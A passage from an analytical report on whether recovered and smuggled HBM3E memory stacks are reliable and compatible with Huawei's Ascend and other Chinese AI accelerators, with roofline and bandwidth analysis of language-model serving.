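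Wang and the workshops may also mean different things by "recover". A company that designs chips might count only a part that meets the original specification and will last for years, while a workshop might count anything that passes a quick test on the day of sale. Price could also matter, because a process that ruins most stacks might have been pointless when each one sold for a few hundred dollars but worthwhile at $4,000.

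Workshops probably recover some working stacks, since customers would be unlikely to keep paying so much for memory that never worked. However, the evidence that they keep paying comes from the same anonymous sources as the evidence that the method works, so it is weaker support than it first appears.

### What the buyer still has to do

The memory maker's original tests are little help with a recovered stack, because they came before the heating and handling that may have damaged it. Someone has to test it again at full speed and across all its data connections, or the slower kind of failure could go unnoticed.

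Even a stack that passes an electrical test can have hidden damage. The researchers who built the imitation HBM stacks used three-dimensional X-ray images to look for voids, misaligned bumps and solder that had not bonded properly. Ultrasound can reveal layers that have separated. Cracks in solder bumps are harder to find with ultrasound because they are usually smaller than flaws in the underfill, and an inspector must first distinguish their echoes. Both methods leave the stack intact, but a buyer can't use either to determine how long it will last.

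Memory makers and their customers normally judge lifetime by putting parts through harsh tests. Do and colleagues recommend combining several, including repeated changes of temperature and power, measurements of warping, and analysis of how the layers fracture. These tests wear out or destroy the parts, so manufacturers test samples and assume the rest of the batch is similar. That assumption works much less well for recovered stacks, because each has its own history of heating and force and may have been removed by a different technician on a different day.

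The contacts on the underside also need restoring. Removal can leave uneven solder and traces of underfill, and some contacts may be missing. To be attached to a new package, the stack needs clean contacts of nearly equal height, because the joints are so small that a slight difference leaves some open. A warped stack causes the same problem even if its contacts are perfect, because it presses too hard in some places and too lightly in others. The resulting joints can be incomplete or already under stress.

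The last step, bonding the stack into an accelerator, is difficult even with new memory. Patterson (2026), in *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research on the "yield risk" and "high scrap costs" of TSMC's method for joining HBM to logic dies. TSMC has years of experience with this and gets its stacks directly from the memory makers. A Chinese packaging firm working with recovered stacks would presumably do worse.

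Small risks add up across the stacks in an accelerator, just as they do across the bonds in a stack. If each of eight stacks has a 95% chance of working after bonding, all eight will work in only about 66% of packages. The 95% figure is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out other ways a package can fail, but it shows why a buyer should care so much about defects that testing misses.

If a stack cracks in the workshop, the smuggler loses one stack. If the flaw is found only after bonding, the buyer may lose the logic dies and seven other stacks, which would be worth $28,000 at the reported price. If the design allows it, the manufacturer might be able to switch off the bad stack and sell the accelerator with an eighth less memory and bandwidth. Trying to replace the stack would heat the rest of the package again.

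It is unclear from the press accounts who bears these losses. It is not known whether Huawei inspects the memory customers bring, or whether a customer gets a replacement accelerator if the memory is bad. A customer who bore that risk would have good reason to pay less for a recovered stack than for a new one.

### How long a recovered stack might last

A stack that works when first installed in an accelerator can still fail sooner than a new one. Do and colleagues describe several ways in which small defects grow during use. A void in a solder joint forces the current through a narrower path, which heats the joint. The heat makes metal atoms move more readily, which enlarges the void and heats the joint further. A small gap between layers traps heat and adds to the stress that widens it. An accelerator is a bad place for a stack with these flaws because the memory is heated by its own operation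 and by the logic die next to it.

This research covers damage during manufacture and normal use, not memory removed from a finished package and installed in another, so it can help identify likely weaknesses but cannot provide a failure rate. No one has published the share of HBM3E stacks that survive removal, tests of the survivors, or an estimate of how long they last in service. Even a reliable count from one workshop would only show how many stacks worked when they were sold, and a buyer needs them to keep working for years.

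## How memory bandwidth limits an AI accelerator

A buyer who risks buying a recovered memory stack is paying largely for bandwidth. A logic die can only process data that has reached it from memory, and according to AI Frontiers, AI chips in practice often sit idle waiting for data. How long they wait depends on the task. The same chip can reach most of its full speed on one part of a language model's work and less than 1% of it on another.

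### The roofline model

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Intensity is high when a task loads a number once and uses it a thousand times, and low when it uses each number only once.

The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in 2009, uses this quantity to estimate how fast a chip can run a task:

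attainable speed = the lesser of (peak compute) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Both terms are in operations per second. On a graph, the attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat, which gives the model its name. The line flattens at the chip's balance point, an intensity equal to peak compute divided by bandwidth. A task below this intensity is memory-bound, so it needs faster memory rather than faster logic to speed up. Above it, the task is compute-bound and faster memory would not help.

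Each chip has its own balance point, so the same operation can be memory-bound on one chip and compute-bound on another (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026). *GQLA* (2026) puts the balance point at about 295 operations per byte for Nvidia's H800 and about 31 for the H20-3e, which has faster memory but only a seventh of the computing power because of export limits. *LatentMoE* (2026) calculates 1,250 for Nvidia's newer GB200. These figures assume different number formats, so they are only roughly comparable, but they show how many operations a modern chip has to perform on each byte it loads to stay busy.

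### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. It answers a request in two stages, which use the weights very differently.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the chip loads each weight once and applies it to every token. Intensity therefore rises with the length of the prompt. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) found that prefill becomes compute-bound beyond roughly 1,000 tokens. In its tests, an Nvidia A100 processing a prompt of about 4,000 tokens left about 97% of its memory bandwidth unused.

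In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must read the weights again, and it does little more than one multiplication and one addition with each weight. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the intensity at one to two operations per byte when the chip serves a single user. At that intensity, a chip with a balance point in the hundreds leaves nearly all its logic idle.

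Decode also reads the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results called keys and values for each token so far. The model uses them to relate a new token to the earlier text without recomputing everything. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chip normally has to read the whole cache at every step, and the cache grows with each token. For Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized Chinese model, Wei and colleagues put the cache for 8,000 tokens of text at about 2 GB.

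Huawei's own tests show that the same chip can be limited by compute in one task and by memory bandwidth in another. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that large matrix multiplications, the main work of prefill, used 77% to 83% of the peak compute of an Ascend 910C logic die but at most 327 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about a fifth of what was available. In a memory-heavy test of attention, the part of the model that reads the KV cache, the same kind of die used 84% of its memory bandwidth.

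A comparison of two Nvidia chips suggests that extra computing power can add little speed in decode. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares the 141 GB H20 with the B300, which has about 45.6 times the peak compute in the number formats used but only 1.67 times the bandwidth. For a single user, the best reported speed was 384 tokens per second on the B300 system and 271 on the H20 system, a ratio of 1.42. That is far closer to the bandwidth ratio than to the compute ratio, although LMSYS had tuned its H20 software heavily for this task, so the result reflects programming as well as hardware.

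### Two Huawei chips with the same compute die

The two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share a compute die and differ mainly in memory, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of bandwidth. Both peak at 1 PFLOPS, or a quadrillion operations per second, in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. The 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while the 950DT has 4 TB/s. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) assigned the 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems, which need less bandwidth, and the 950DT to decode and training.

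Dividing peak compute by bandwidth gives balance points of 625 operations per byte for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT.

Suppose a chip must read 40 GB of weights to produce each token. This is close to the amount for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that uses 37 billion weights per token, or 37 GB at one byte each. The 950PR needs 25 milliseconds to read 40 GB, so it can produce at most 40 tokens per second for a single user. The 950DT needs 10 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 100. The arithmetic for one token, about 80 billion operations, would take either chip only 0.08 milliseconds. The logic is busy about 0.3% of the time on the 950PR and 0.8% on the 950DT, so doubling its speed would make almost no difference to either chip.

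These are upper limits. The calculation leaves out the KV cache, which adds to the data the chip must read, and assumes that the model fits on one chip, although DeepSeek-V3 does not. It also assumes that each reading of the weights yields exactly one token, although some software can get more.

Overhead may be the biggest factor that the simple bandwidth calculation omits. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed small models on four Nvidia chips, with one user at a time. One model reached 81% of the calculated maximum speed on the L4, which has only 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, but 27% on the H100, which has 3.35 TB/s. Part of the gap came from the time the host computer spent launching each small step, and removing most of that delay made the H100 about 1.26 times faster.

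Fixed delays like these take up a larger share of the time when memory is fast, so they shrink the advantage of better memory. If every token took an extra 10 milliseconds on both Huawei chips, their speeds would drop to about 29 and 50 tokens per second, and the 950DT's lead would fall from 2.5 times to 1.75 times. Chen used models of 7 to 8 billion weights and fairly basic software, so the loss should be smaller for a large model on a well-tuned system.

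### Serving many users at once

Companies usually group requests from many users into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to a token for every user. With one-byte weights, the chip performs about two operations per user for every byte of weights it reads. The 950DT would reach its balance point at about 125 users and the 950PR at about 313.

KV caches limit the benefit of batching. Each user has a separate conversation and therefore a separate cache, so adding users adds memory reads as well as arithmetic. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows that when users do not share a cache, arithmetic intensity approaches a fixed limit as the batch grows, and that this limit is lower for longer texts.

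The table continues the Huawei example with 2 GB of cache per user, the figure for Qwen3-32B. It includes only the time spent reading memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and the 950DT has 144 GB.

| Users | Data read per step | 950PR, tokens per second | 950DT, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 GB | 38 | 95 |
| 20 | 80 GB | 20 each, 400 in total | 50 each, 1,000 in total |
| 44 | 128 GB | 12.5 each, 550 in total | 31 each, 1,375 in total |
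| 52 | 144 GB | does not fit | 28 each, 1,444 in total |

Both chips fill their memory long before they have enough users to keep the logic busy. When its memory is full, the 950PR spends 80 milliseconds per step reading from it and needs about 4 milliseconds for the arithmetic on the weights. Batching makes both chips far more productive, but it does not remove the 950DT's advantage.

Measurements on real chips show the same flattening. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on an H100 and raised the batch from 1 to 256 requests, but output rose only 33.8 times. Profiling showed that memory bandwidth still limited attention at large batch sizes, whereas many engineers had assumed that output levels off because the logic is fully busy. The models tested were old and small, and newer ones have smaller caches, so the effect may be weaker today.

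In Huawei's tests, giving each user faster answers reduced the total output of each chip. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each Ascend 910C in the decode cluster could serve 96 users of DeepSeek-R1 at about 20 tokens per second each, for a total of 1,943 tokens per second. To give each user about 67 tokens per second, Huawei had to cut the number of users per chip to 8, and the total fell to 538. A company with slow memory can therefore still serve many people cheaply if they are willing to wait, but it will struggle to offer fast answers at a reasonable cost.

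### When the model does not fit

Each stack of HBM adds capacity as well as bandwidth, and capacity is a separate limit. A model's weights and KV caches share this memory, so a chip with too little has to serve fewer users or shorter texts, or hold only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 takes up 647 GiB with most of its weights stored in one byte each, according to *IndexServe* (2026). It would need at least six chips with 128 GB or five with 144 GB, not counting useful room for caches.

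Splitting a model across chips increases the total bandwidth, because each chip reads only its share of the weights and all the chips read at the same time. In principle, eight slow chips can read a model faster than one fast chip. But the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek on Ascend 910Cs in which sending data between the parts of the model accounted for about 36% of the total delay, even over Huawei's very fast network.

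LMSYS could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server of eight H20s at up to 271 tokens per second for a single user, but a text of a million tokens left no room for a second user. Spreading the model over two servers made room for four users with texts of that length but lowered the top single-user speed to 174 tokens per second. LMSYS chose the two-server setup for its low-latency service because it needed the capacity.

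Splitting a model across devices can also make more work for programmers. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) spread a 540 GB model over sixteen Ascend devices with 64 GB each. The software could divide certain layers among only eight devices, so Yu also had to split the model into two successive stages. This exposed bugs that Huawei's usual setup had never triggered, including one that corrupted the output without any error message. Across two projects, Yu needed twelve patches to get the models working. More memory per device would have reduced the need for such a complicated arrangement, though it would not have fixed the software.

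### Training and reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of existing text. The chip processes many tokens together, as in prefill, so it can reuse each weight. It must also write intermediate results to memory and read them back to work out how to adjust the weights, but Patel and colleagues say that training is compute-bound more often than not. Huawei still recommends the 950DT for training, which suggests that the company considers 1.6 TB/s too little.

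Reinforcement learning is more like decode. The model writes many answers, another program or model scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) finds that writing the answers takes nearly 70% of the total time on average. As developers put more effort into this training, a shortage of memory bandwidth slows down developing models as well as using them.

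### Can other methods replace bandwidth?

China could plausibly manage with less HBM. Engineers can design models that read less data from memory, reserve HBM for the work that needs it, and write software that does more with each byte. Epoch AI accepts that better algorithms could make other kinds of memory more practical, but adds that they would also help Nvidia. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support much of this case, though the savings vary.

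Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, contain many groups of weights called experts and use only a few for each token. According to *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token. For a single user, this greatly reduces the bandwidth needed, although the chips still have to store all 1.6 trillion weights.

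The saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens need different experts. The formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) implies that if each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a batch of 32 tokens needs about 64% of the experts and a batch of 100 needs about 96%. The chip then reads almost the whole model, but each expert processes only a few tokens, so intensity stays low. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) estimates that sparse models need batches in the thousands to become compute-bound. *Sieve* (2026) finds that many experts in recent sparse models remain memory-bound even in large batches, whereas almost none did in Mixtral, an older sparse model, once the batch reached 64.

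The evidence for running prefill and decode on separate chips is stronger. Wei and colleagues ran prefill on four Tenstorrent chips with GDDR, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, and decode on one A100 with HBM. This system handled up to 3.2 times as many requests within set time limits as two A100s sharing the work, although it did worse on the smallest model. The Tenstorrent chips cost about $1,300 each. The experiment covered models of up to 32 billion weights, much smaller than DeepSeek's, but it used real hardware and supports the reasoning behind Huawei's 950PR.

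The A100 with HBM still did all the decoding, so this shows only that prefill can use other memory. In Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1, 96 accelerators handled prefill and 160 handled decode. If the prefill chips had used other memory, Huawei would have saved three eighths of the HBM, assuming it needed the same number of chips. The saving would be larger for a service with long prompts and short answers, and smaller for models that reason at length before answering.

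Software can also make each reading of the weights produce more than one token. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. Huawei's version guessed one extra token and increased output by 6% to 49% in tests, assuming the guess was right 70% of the time. The gains were largest in small batches. A more elaborate version from LMSYS did much better, cutting the time per token by about three quarters for a single user and by more than half in larger batches. In a sparse model, checking several tokens at once uses more experts, which should cancel much of the gain. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) finds that the loss is smaller than the number of bytes read would suggest. However, Yu found the technique unstable on Ascend hardware and recommends turning it off when it causes trouble.

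Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the amount of data the chip must read. Going from eight bits to four would halve the 40 GB in the Huawei example and double both ceilings, to 80 and 200 tokens per second. In practice, the gain depends on the program that unpacks the weights. Chen compared three ways of storing a model in four bits instead of sixteen on an L4. Using a quarter of the bits should make the model up to four times faster, but one method made it 3.6 times faster, another 1.4 times, and the third barely helped.

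Engineers can shrink the KV cache or move part of it out of HBM. The Ascend systems in *IndexServe* keep the full cache in ordinary DRAM and bring only selected parts into HBM, which works because the newer DeepSeek models use only part of the earlier text for each token. Patel and colleagues describe other systems that similarly keep the constantly used parts in HBM and the rest in cheaper memory.

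General software tuning brings further gains. PyTorch reports that within months of DeepSeek-V4's release, software changes had raised output on Nvidia's GB300 by 2.1 to 2.6 times at the same speed per user. That gain is comparable to the difference in bandwidth between Huawei's two chips, so a company with slower memory could outperform one with faster memory if its software were much better.

But a company with fast memory can use most of these savings too. As long as bandwidth limits both Huawei chips, halving the data they read makes both twice as fast, and the 950DT is still 2.5 times as fast as the other. Its lead starts to shrink only when the work takes more than 250 operations per byte read, and disappears at 625. Prefill can reach that range, but decode generally doesn't, especially with long texts or users who want quick answers.

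Developers also tend to use up the memory they save. Patel and colleagues observe that whenever accelerators gain memory, model designers soon fill it with more weights and longer texts. DeepSeek made its caches smaller and its models sparser, but between V3 and V4-Pro it also increased its total weights from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, and those used for each token from 37 billion to 49 billion.

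## Which Chinese accelerators can use HBM3E

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, planned for the second half of 2026, and Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, appear able to use HBM3E. The 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, uses older memory, and the 950PR probably doesn't use standard HBM at all.

### Why stacks are not interchangeable

Every accelerator needs a memory controller, the circuit that schedules each read and write. In traditional designs it sits on the logic die, according to Nvidia's announcement of a product that moves it into the memory. The interface circuits next to it send and receive the electrical signals. Engineers design both for a particular kind of memory and can't change them once the foundry has made the die.

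These circuits also take up a lot of silicon. Nvidia says its custom memory, NVHBM, needs up to 67% less area for interface and supporting circuits than standard HBM4E, which leaves up to 30% more of the main die for other uses. Designers therefore have good reason not to add circuits for a second generation of memory just in case it becomes available.

HBM3E is a faster version of HBM3, so a controller for HBM3 can generally run it, but no faster than the controller allows. A controller built only for HBM2E cannot operate HBM3 or HBM3E. HBM2E and HBM3 both have 1,024 data connections, but HBM2E divides them into eight independent channels and HBM3 into sixteen, and HBM3 runs at a lower voltage. HBM4 has 2,048 connections and needs a different interface.

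Stacks of the right generation must also match one another in speed and capacity. An accelerator normally spreads its data evenly so that all its stacks work at once. One slow stack would hold up the others, and one small stack would leave part of the others' capacity unused. A buyer with seven 36 GB stacks and one 24 GB stack could normally use only 24 GB of each.

Finally, the contacts under a stack have to line up with the wiring in the interposer, the slab that connects memory to logic. If the contacts are arranged differently, a packaging firm could order a new interposer. That should be much easier than redesigning the logic die, but it would not help if the controller were incompatible with the memory. Swapping eight-layer and twelve-layer stacks of the same generation is far simpler, because makers give them the same connections and keep both within the same height limit.

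### Huawei's chips compared

The capacities and bandwidths below are Huawei's own figures. Most come from what Xu announced in 2025 or from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which reported them after Huawei updated its plans in September 2026. The arrangements for the 960DT and 970 are calculated assuming 36 GB stacks.

| Ascend chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Likely arrangement | Bandwidth per stack | Suited to HBM3E? |
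|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C (2025) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Eight 16 GB stacks of HBM2E | 0.4 TB/s | No, older interface |
| 950PR (early 2026) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Slower memory, perhaps close to LPDDR | n/a | No |
| 950DT (late 2026) | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Four stacks of 24 or 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s | Probably |
| 960DT (early 2027) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Eight stacks of 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s | Probably, near top speed |
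| 960PR (late 2027) | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | Perhaps the same type as the 950PR | n/a | Unlikely |
| 970 (2028) | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | Eight stacks of 36 GB | 1.8 TB/s | No, too slow |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C with eight memory stacks and a total bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s. That is 0.4 TB/s per stack, almost exactly the speed of Samsung's first HBM2E, which is older than HBM3E. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that TechInsights took the chip apart and found Korean memory of an older generation.

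TSMC responded that the logic die in the teardown was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. A die's memory interface can't be changed after it is made, so Huawei has to pair its stock of old dies with its stock of old memory.

Epoch AI is somewhat inconsistent on this point. It assumes that smugglers brought in HBM3 or HBM3E in both 2025 and 2026, but assigns the 2025 memory to the 910C. That would work only if the chip could accept both generations, and there is no sign of this in the teardown. A simpler explanation is that any smuggled memory in the 910C was HBM2E, the type involved in the CoAsia and Faraday trade that SemiAnalysis describes.

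### The 950PR's cheaper memory

The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei calls this memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the slower memory used in phones. Its evidence includes a purported photograph of the chip, in which the large modules that seem to be memory sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM.

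The photograph may not be genuine, and Epoch AI says CXMT could have designed a custom memory somewhere between the two types. But the bandwidth alone makes ordinary HBM unlikely. Two HBM3 stacks would deliver 1.6 TB/s, so a chip with 128 GB of HBM would normally have far more bandwidth.

Huawei seems to be selling the 950PR with slightly less memory than it announced. TrendForce, citing Chinese reports, lists 112 GB of memory for the 950PR and 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the Atlas 350 card built around it. Both numbers are exactly seven eighths of the figures Huawei announced. The package may have eight equal memory modules with one missing or switched off, perhaps so that Huawei can sell chips with a faulty module. This is a guess based on the ratio, and Huawei may have had other reasons.

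If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's package, the chip could not use a smuggled HBM3E stack, whatever HiBL is. The package would have no position for the stack next to the logic dies and probably no controller to run it. Huawei evidently intends to keep making this kind of chip. Epoch AI saw no plan in Huawei's roadmap to rely on non-HBM memory again, but the September update included a 960PR with exactly 1.5 times the 950PR's memory capacity and bandwidth. The simplest explanation is that the 960PR will have more of the same memory.

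### Four places for memory in the 950DT

Huawei's documentation lists four HBM stacks in the 950DT, according to Epoch AI. The chip has 4 TB/s of bandwidth and 144 GB of memory, or 1 TB/s and 36 GB per stack. The next table compares the chip with four stacks of each HBM generation that makers have sold in volume.

| Memory | Total capacity | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Four HBM2E stacks | 64 GB | 1.6 to 1.8 TB/s |
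| Four HBM3 stacks | 64 or 96 GB | 3.3 TB/s |
| Four HBM3E stacks | 96 or 144 GB | about 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

Only HBM3E reaches both the bandwidth and capacity figures for the 950DT. Epoch AI says the chip needs "HBM3-class memory or better", which slightly overstates what HBM3 can do. At its standard speed, HBM3 would leave the chip almost a fifth short of its advertised bandwidth. The larger version also uses 36 GB stacks, which memory makers have sold as HBM3E but not as HBM3.

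Nvidia's B300 is a useful comparison because TechInsights found that it uses twelve-layer HBM3E. Its eight stacks provide 8 TB/s in total, which is also 1 TB/s each. The larger 950DT's memory therefore looks like half of a B300's.

If the 950DT has the usual 1,024 connections per stack, each one has to carry about 7.8 gigabits per second. HBM3 carries 6.4 and HBM3E usually 8.0 or more. An HBM3E stack rated at 1.2 TB/s could run about a sixth below its full speed and still be fast enough. This may help buyers of recovered stacks, some of which could work reliably but not at their original speed. A stack damaged enough to reach only HBM3 speeds would be too slow.

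The 96 GB version has the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth as the 144 GB version, which suggests that it isn't a defective 144 GB chip. Epoch AI notes that losing one of the four stacks would leave 108 GB and 3 TB/s. It thinks Huawei uses eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, probably because CXMT finds them easier to make. Micron's HBM3E comes in the same two heights, so the 96 GB 950DT could use foreign eight-layer stacks, which are more common and less fragile than twelve-layer ones, as well as Chinese stacks.

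### Why the old stockpile does not fit

Chinese companies bought millions of foreign HBM stacks before the export controls took effect, but Epoch AI says the Samsung memory in that stockpile was largely 16 GB HBM2E. Even if the interface were compatible, four of those stacks would give a 950DT only 64 GB of memory and at most 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth. That is half the memory of a 950PR and hardly more bandwidth, so the 950DT would be poor at decode, which Huawei designed it for.

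The 950DT has room for four memory stacks, but Huawei would need nine or ten HBM2E stacks to reach 4 TB/s. Epoch AI puts the 950DT's logic dies at about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the 910C, and suggests that Huawei shrank them because SMIC would otherwise have lost too many to defects. Smaller dies have less edge along which to place memory, so each stack has to supply more bandwidth. If the old and new dies were square, each side would have shrunk from about 26 millimetres to 20.

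Huawei can still use older memory such as HBM2E in additional 910Cs if it has logic dies for them, but no amount of it will work in the newer decode chips. A Chinese buyer could therefore have access to plenty of HBM2E and still pay a high price for HBM3E.

### Who makes HiBL and HiZQ?

Huawei calls the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0. Xu described both HiZQ and HiBL as proprietary HBM. In *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*, Tom's Hardware considered it a bold claim that Huawei's in-house memory would compete with products from SK hynix and Samsung. More than a year later, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that the memory still had no named source.

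Huawei might call the memory "proprietary" because it designed the memory and paid another company to make it, or because it specified the finished stack and bought ordinary DRAM dies to go inside. It might also be using its own name for a product that other companies would call HBM3E. Huawei's statement that it developed the memory does not show which company made the DRAM.

Epoch AI considers CXMT a possible supplier for both chips. It expects CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory company, to supply HBM for the 950DT, with smuggled stacks making up some of the rest. The 96 GB version is some evidence for this, since Huawei would have little reason to offer it if twelve-layer stacks were easy to get.

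TrendForce (2026) reported in June that Huawei planned to put the 950DT on its cloud service in August 2026, ahead of its original fourth-quarter date, and expected the AI company DeepSeek to be among the first to deploy it. The main difficulty is reconciling this schedule with Downing's statement in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. The two are consistent if the first 950DTs used a small early batch of Chinese memory. Otherwise, at least some of their stacks must have come from abroad. A teardown of a 950DT would help settle this by identifying who made the DRAM dies.

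Huawei is also developing memory that is clearly different from HBM3E. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company will present a design with 4,096 data connections, four times as many as HBM3E, at a chip conference in February 2027. The design also includes memory controllers, which standard HBM leaves to the logic die.

If Huawei builds an accelerator around this memory, smuggled HBM3E will not fit it. The planned Ascend 980 might be such a chip. ServerNews lists it for 2029 with 384 GB of memory and 38.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Eight stacks could supply that if each had 4,096 connections running at about 9.4 gigabits per second. However, nothing published connects the design to the 980, and many chips that companies present at conferences never reach production.

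### The 960DT and Huawei's request to its customers

The most direct evidence that Huawei needs foreign HBM3E is that it reportedly told customers its unreleased 960DT chip will use Korean memory. Accounts of The Information's report differ on how much. Stan writes that the chip will run "largely" on Korean memory, which implies more than half. 서, writing in Korean, says the Korean companies' HBM will make up a considerable part, which could mean a smaller share alongside Chinese memory.

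Changes in Huawei's public plans fit the report. In September 2025, Xu said that the Ascend 960 would have twice the memory and bandwidth of the 950, or 288 GB and 8 TB/s for the decode version, and arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027. A year later, Huawei had raised the bandwidth to 9.6 TB/s and moved the release up about nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, as Cooter (2026) also reported in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*.

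With eight stacks, the original plan for the 960DT required 1 TB/s from each stack, the same as in the 950DT. The new plan requires 1.2 TB/s, which is what Micron advertises for its HBM3E, so a 36 GB stack of HBM3E now matches the 960DT's requirements in both capacity and bandwidth. One would expect this change if Huawei had decided to use Korean HBM3E. Memory already on sale would also be easier to have ready nine months early than memory still in development.

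But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because HBM3E is an obvious target for any company designing its own memory, and a Chinese stack meant to equal it would produce the same totals. Huawei may also have brought the chip forward for reasons unrelated to memory. The figure of eight stacks is also an assumption, although 서 says AI accelerators usually have six to eight.

ServerNews reports that online sources expect the 960DT to use HiZQ, Huawei's own alternative to HBM. This is compatible with The Information's account if HiZQ is a specification that memory from more than one maker can meet. Huawei might also have planned to use Chinese memory and then found that it could not get enough. If HiZQ has its own interface, however, either The Information's sources are wrong about the 960DT or Huawei is making a separate logic die for foreign memory, which seems an expensive way to deal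 with a shortage.

Huawei reportedly asked customers to supply memory stacks for the 960DT, which suggests that the chip has a standard memory interface. Customers can buy only the memory that is on the market, so the request would make sense only if the 960DT could use ordinary HBM3E. This holds only if Huawei really made the request. According to 서, Huawei described the 960DT as among the most powerful processors that China can make by itself, which would be an odd description of a chip that needs Korean memory.

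A customer that agreed to supply its own memory would need a lot of it. Huawei puts 64 of the 950DT chips in one cabinet, which requires 256 stacks. The 960DT appears to need twice as many stacks per chip, and ServerNews says that Huawei can link up to 4,096 of these chips, so a full cluster would take almost 33,000 stacks. Those stacks would all have to be the same size and run at about 9.4 gigabits per second per connection, close to the speed of the fastest HBM3E sold. The 960DT would therefore be much less tolerant than the 950DT of recovered stacks that had lost some speed.

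HBM3E may not remain useful for Huawei's flagship chips for long. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, has the same 288 GB of memory as the 960DT but 50% more bandwidth. If it uses eight stacks, each would have to deliver 1.8 TB/s, which is well beyond HBM3E and slightly below the HBM4 standard. Anyone hoarding HBM3E for Huawei's best chips probably has about two years to use it, although older accelerators will presumably stay in production for some time afterward.

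### Other Chinese accelerators

Some AI chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors can't use smuggled HBM3E because they use other kinds of memory. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, built its MLU370 of 2021 with LPDDR5. Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin chose GDDR6, a type of graphics memory, for its second-generation chip that year, and the graphics chip company Moore Threads used it in its MTT S4000 in 2023. These products show that a company can sell an AI chip without HBM if its customers accept the lower bandwidth.

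Other designs also use HBM2E, the same generation as the 910C. The BR100, which the Shanghai company Biren presented in 2022, has 64 GB of it. In 2025 Chinese state television showed specifications for an accelerator from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, with 96 GB of HBM2E. The old stockpile is more useful for chips like these than newer stacks are.

MetaX, another Shanghai company, is the clearest exception. It announced its C600 in 2025 with 144 GB of HBM3E, which could be four 36 GB stacks or six 24 GB stacks. In principle, the chip could use the same memory that smugglers sell. The announcement does not show where MetaX gets its memory, and the company may have bought some before the controls or found a Chinese supplier.

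These are the companies' published specifications, not teardown results, and most describe chips that are several years old. Newer designs probably rely more on HBM. Epoch AI expects Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba to compete with Huawei for Chinese-made HBM as they increase production, which would give them a reason to look for foreign stacks too. For now, Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic production of AI computing power to Huawei, so demand for smuggled HBM3E depends mostly on how many 950DTs and 960DTs Huawei can build.

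## The stockpile of foreign memory and how fast it is running out

Before the US controls took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of it Samsung's HBM2E. Huawei has been building Ascend 910Cs with it since then. Based on a model, Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, but the evidence from 2026 is only indirect.

### How the stockpile grew

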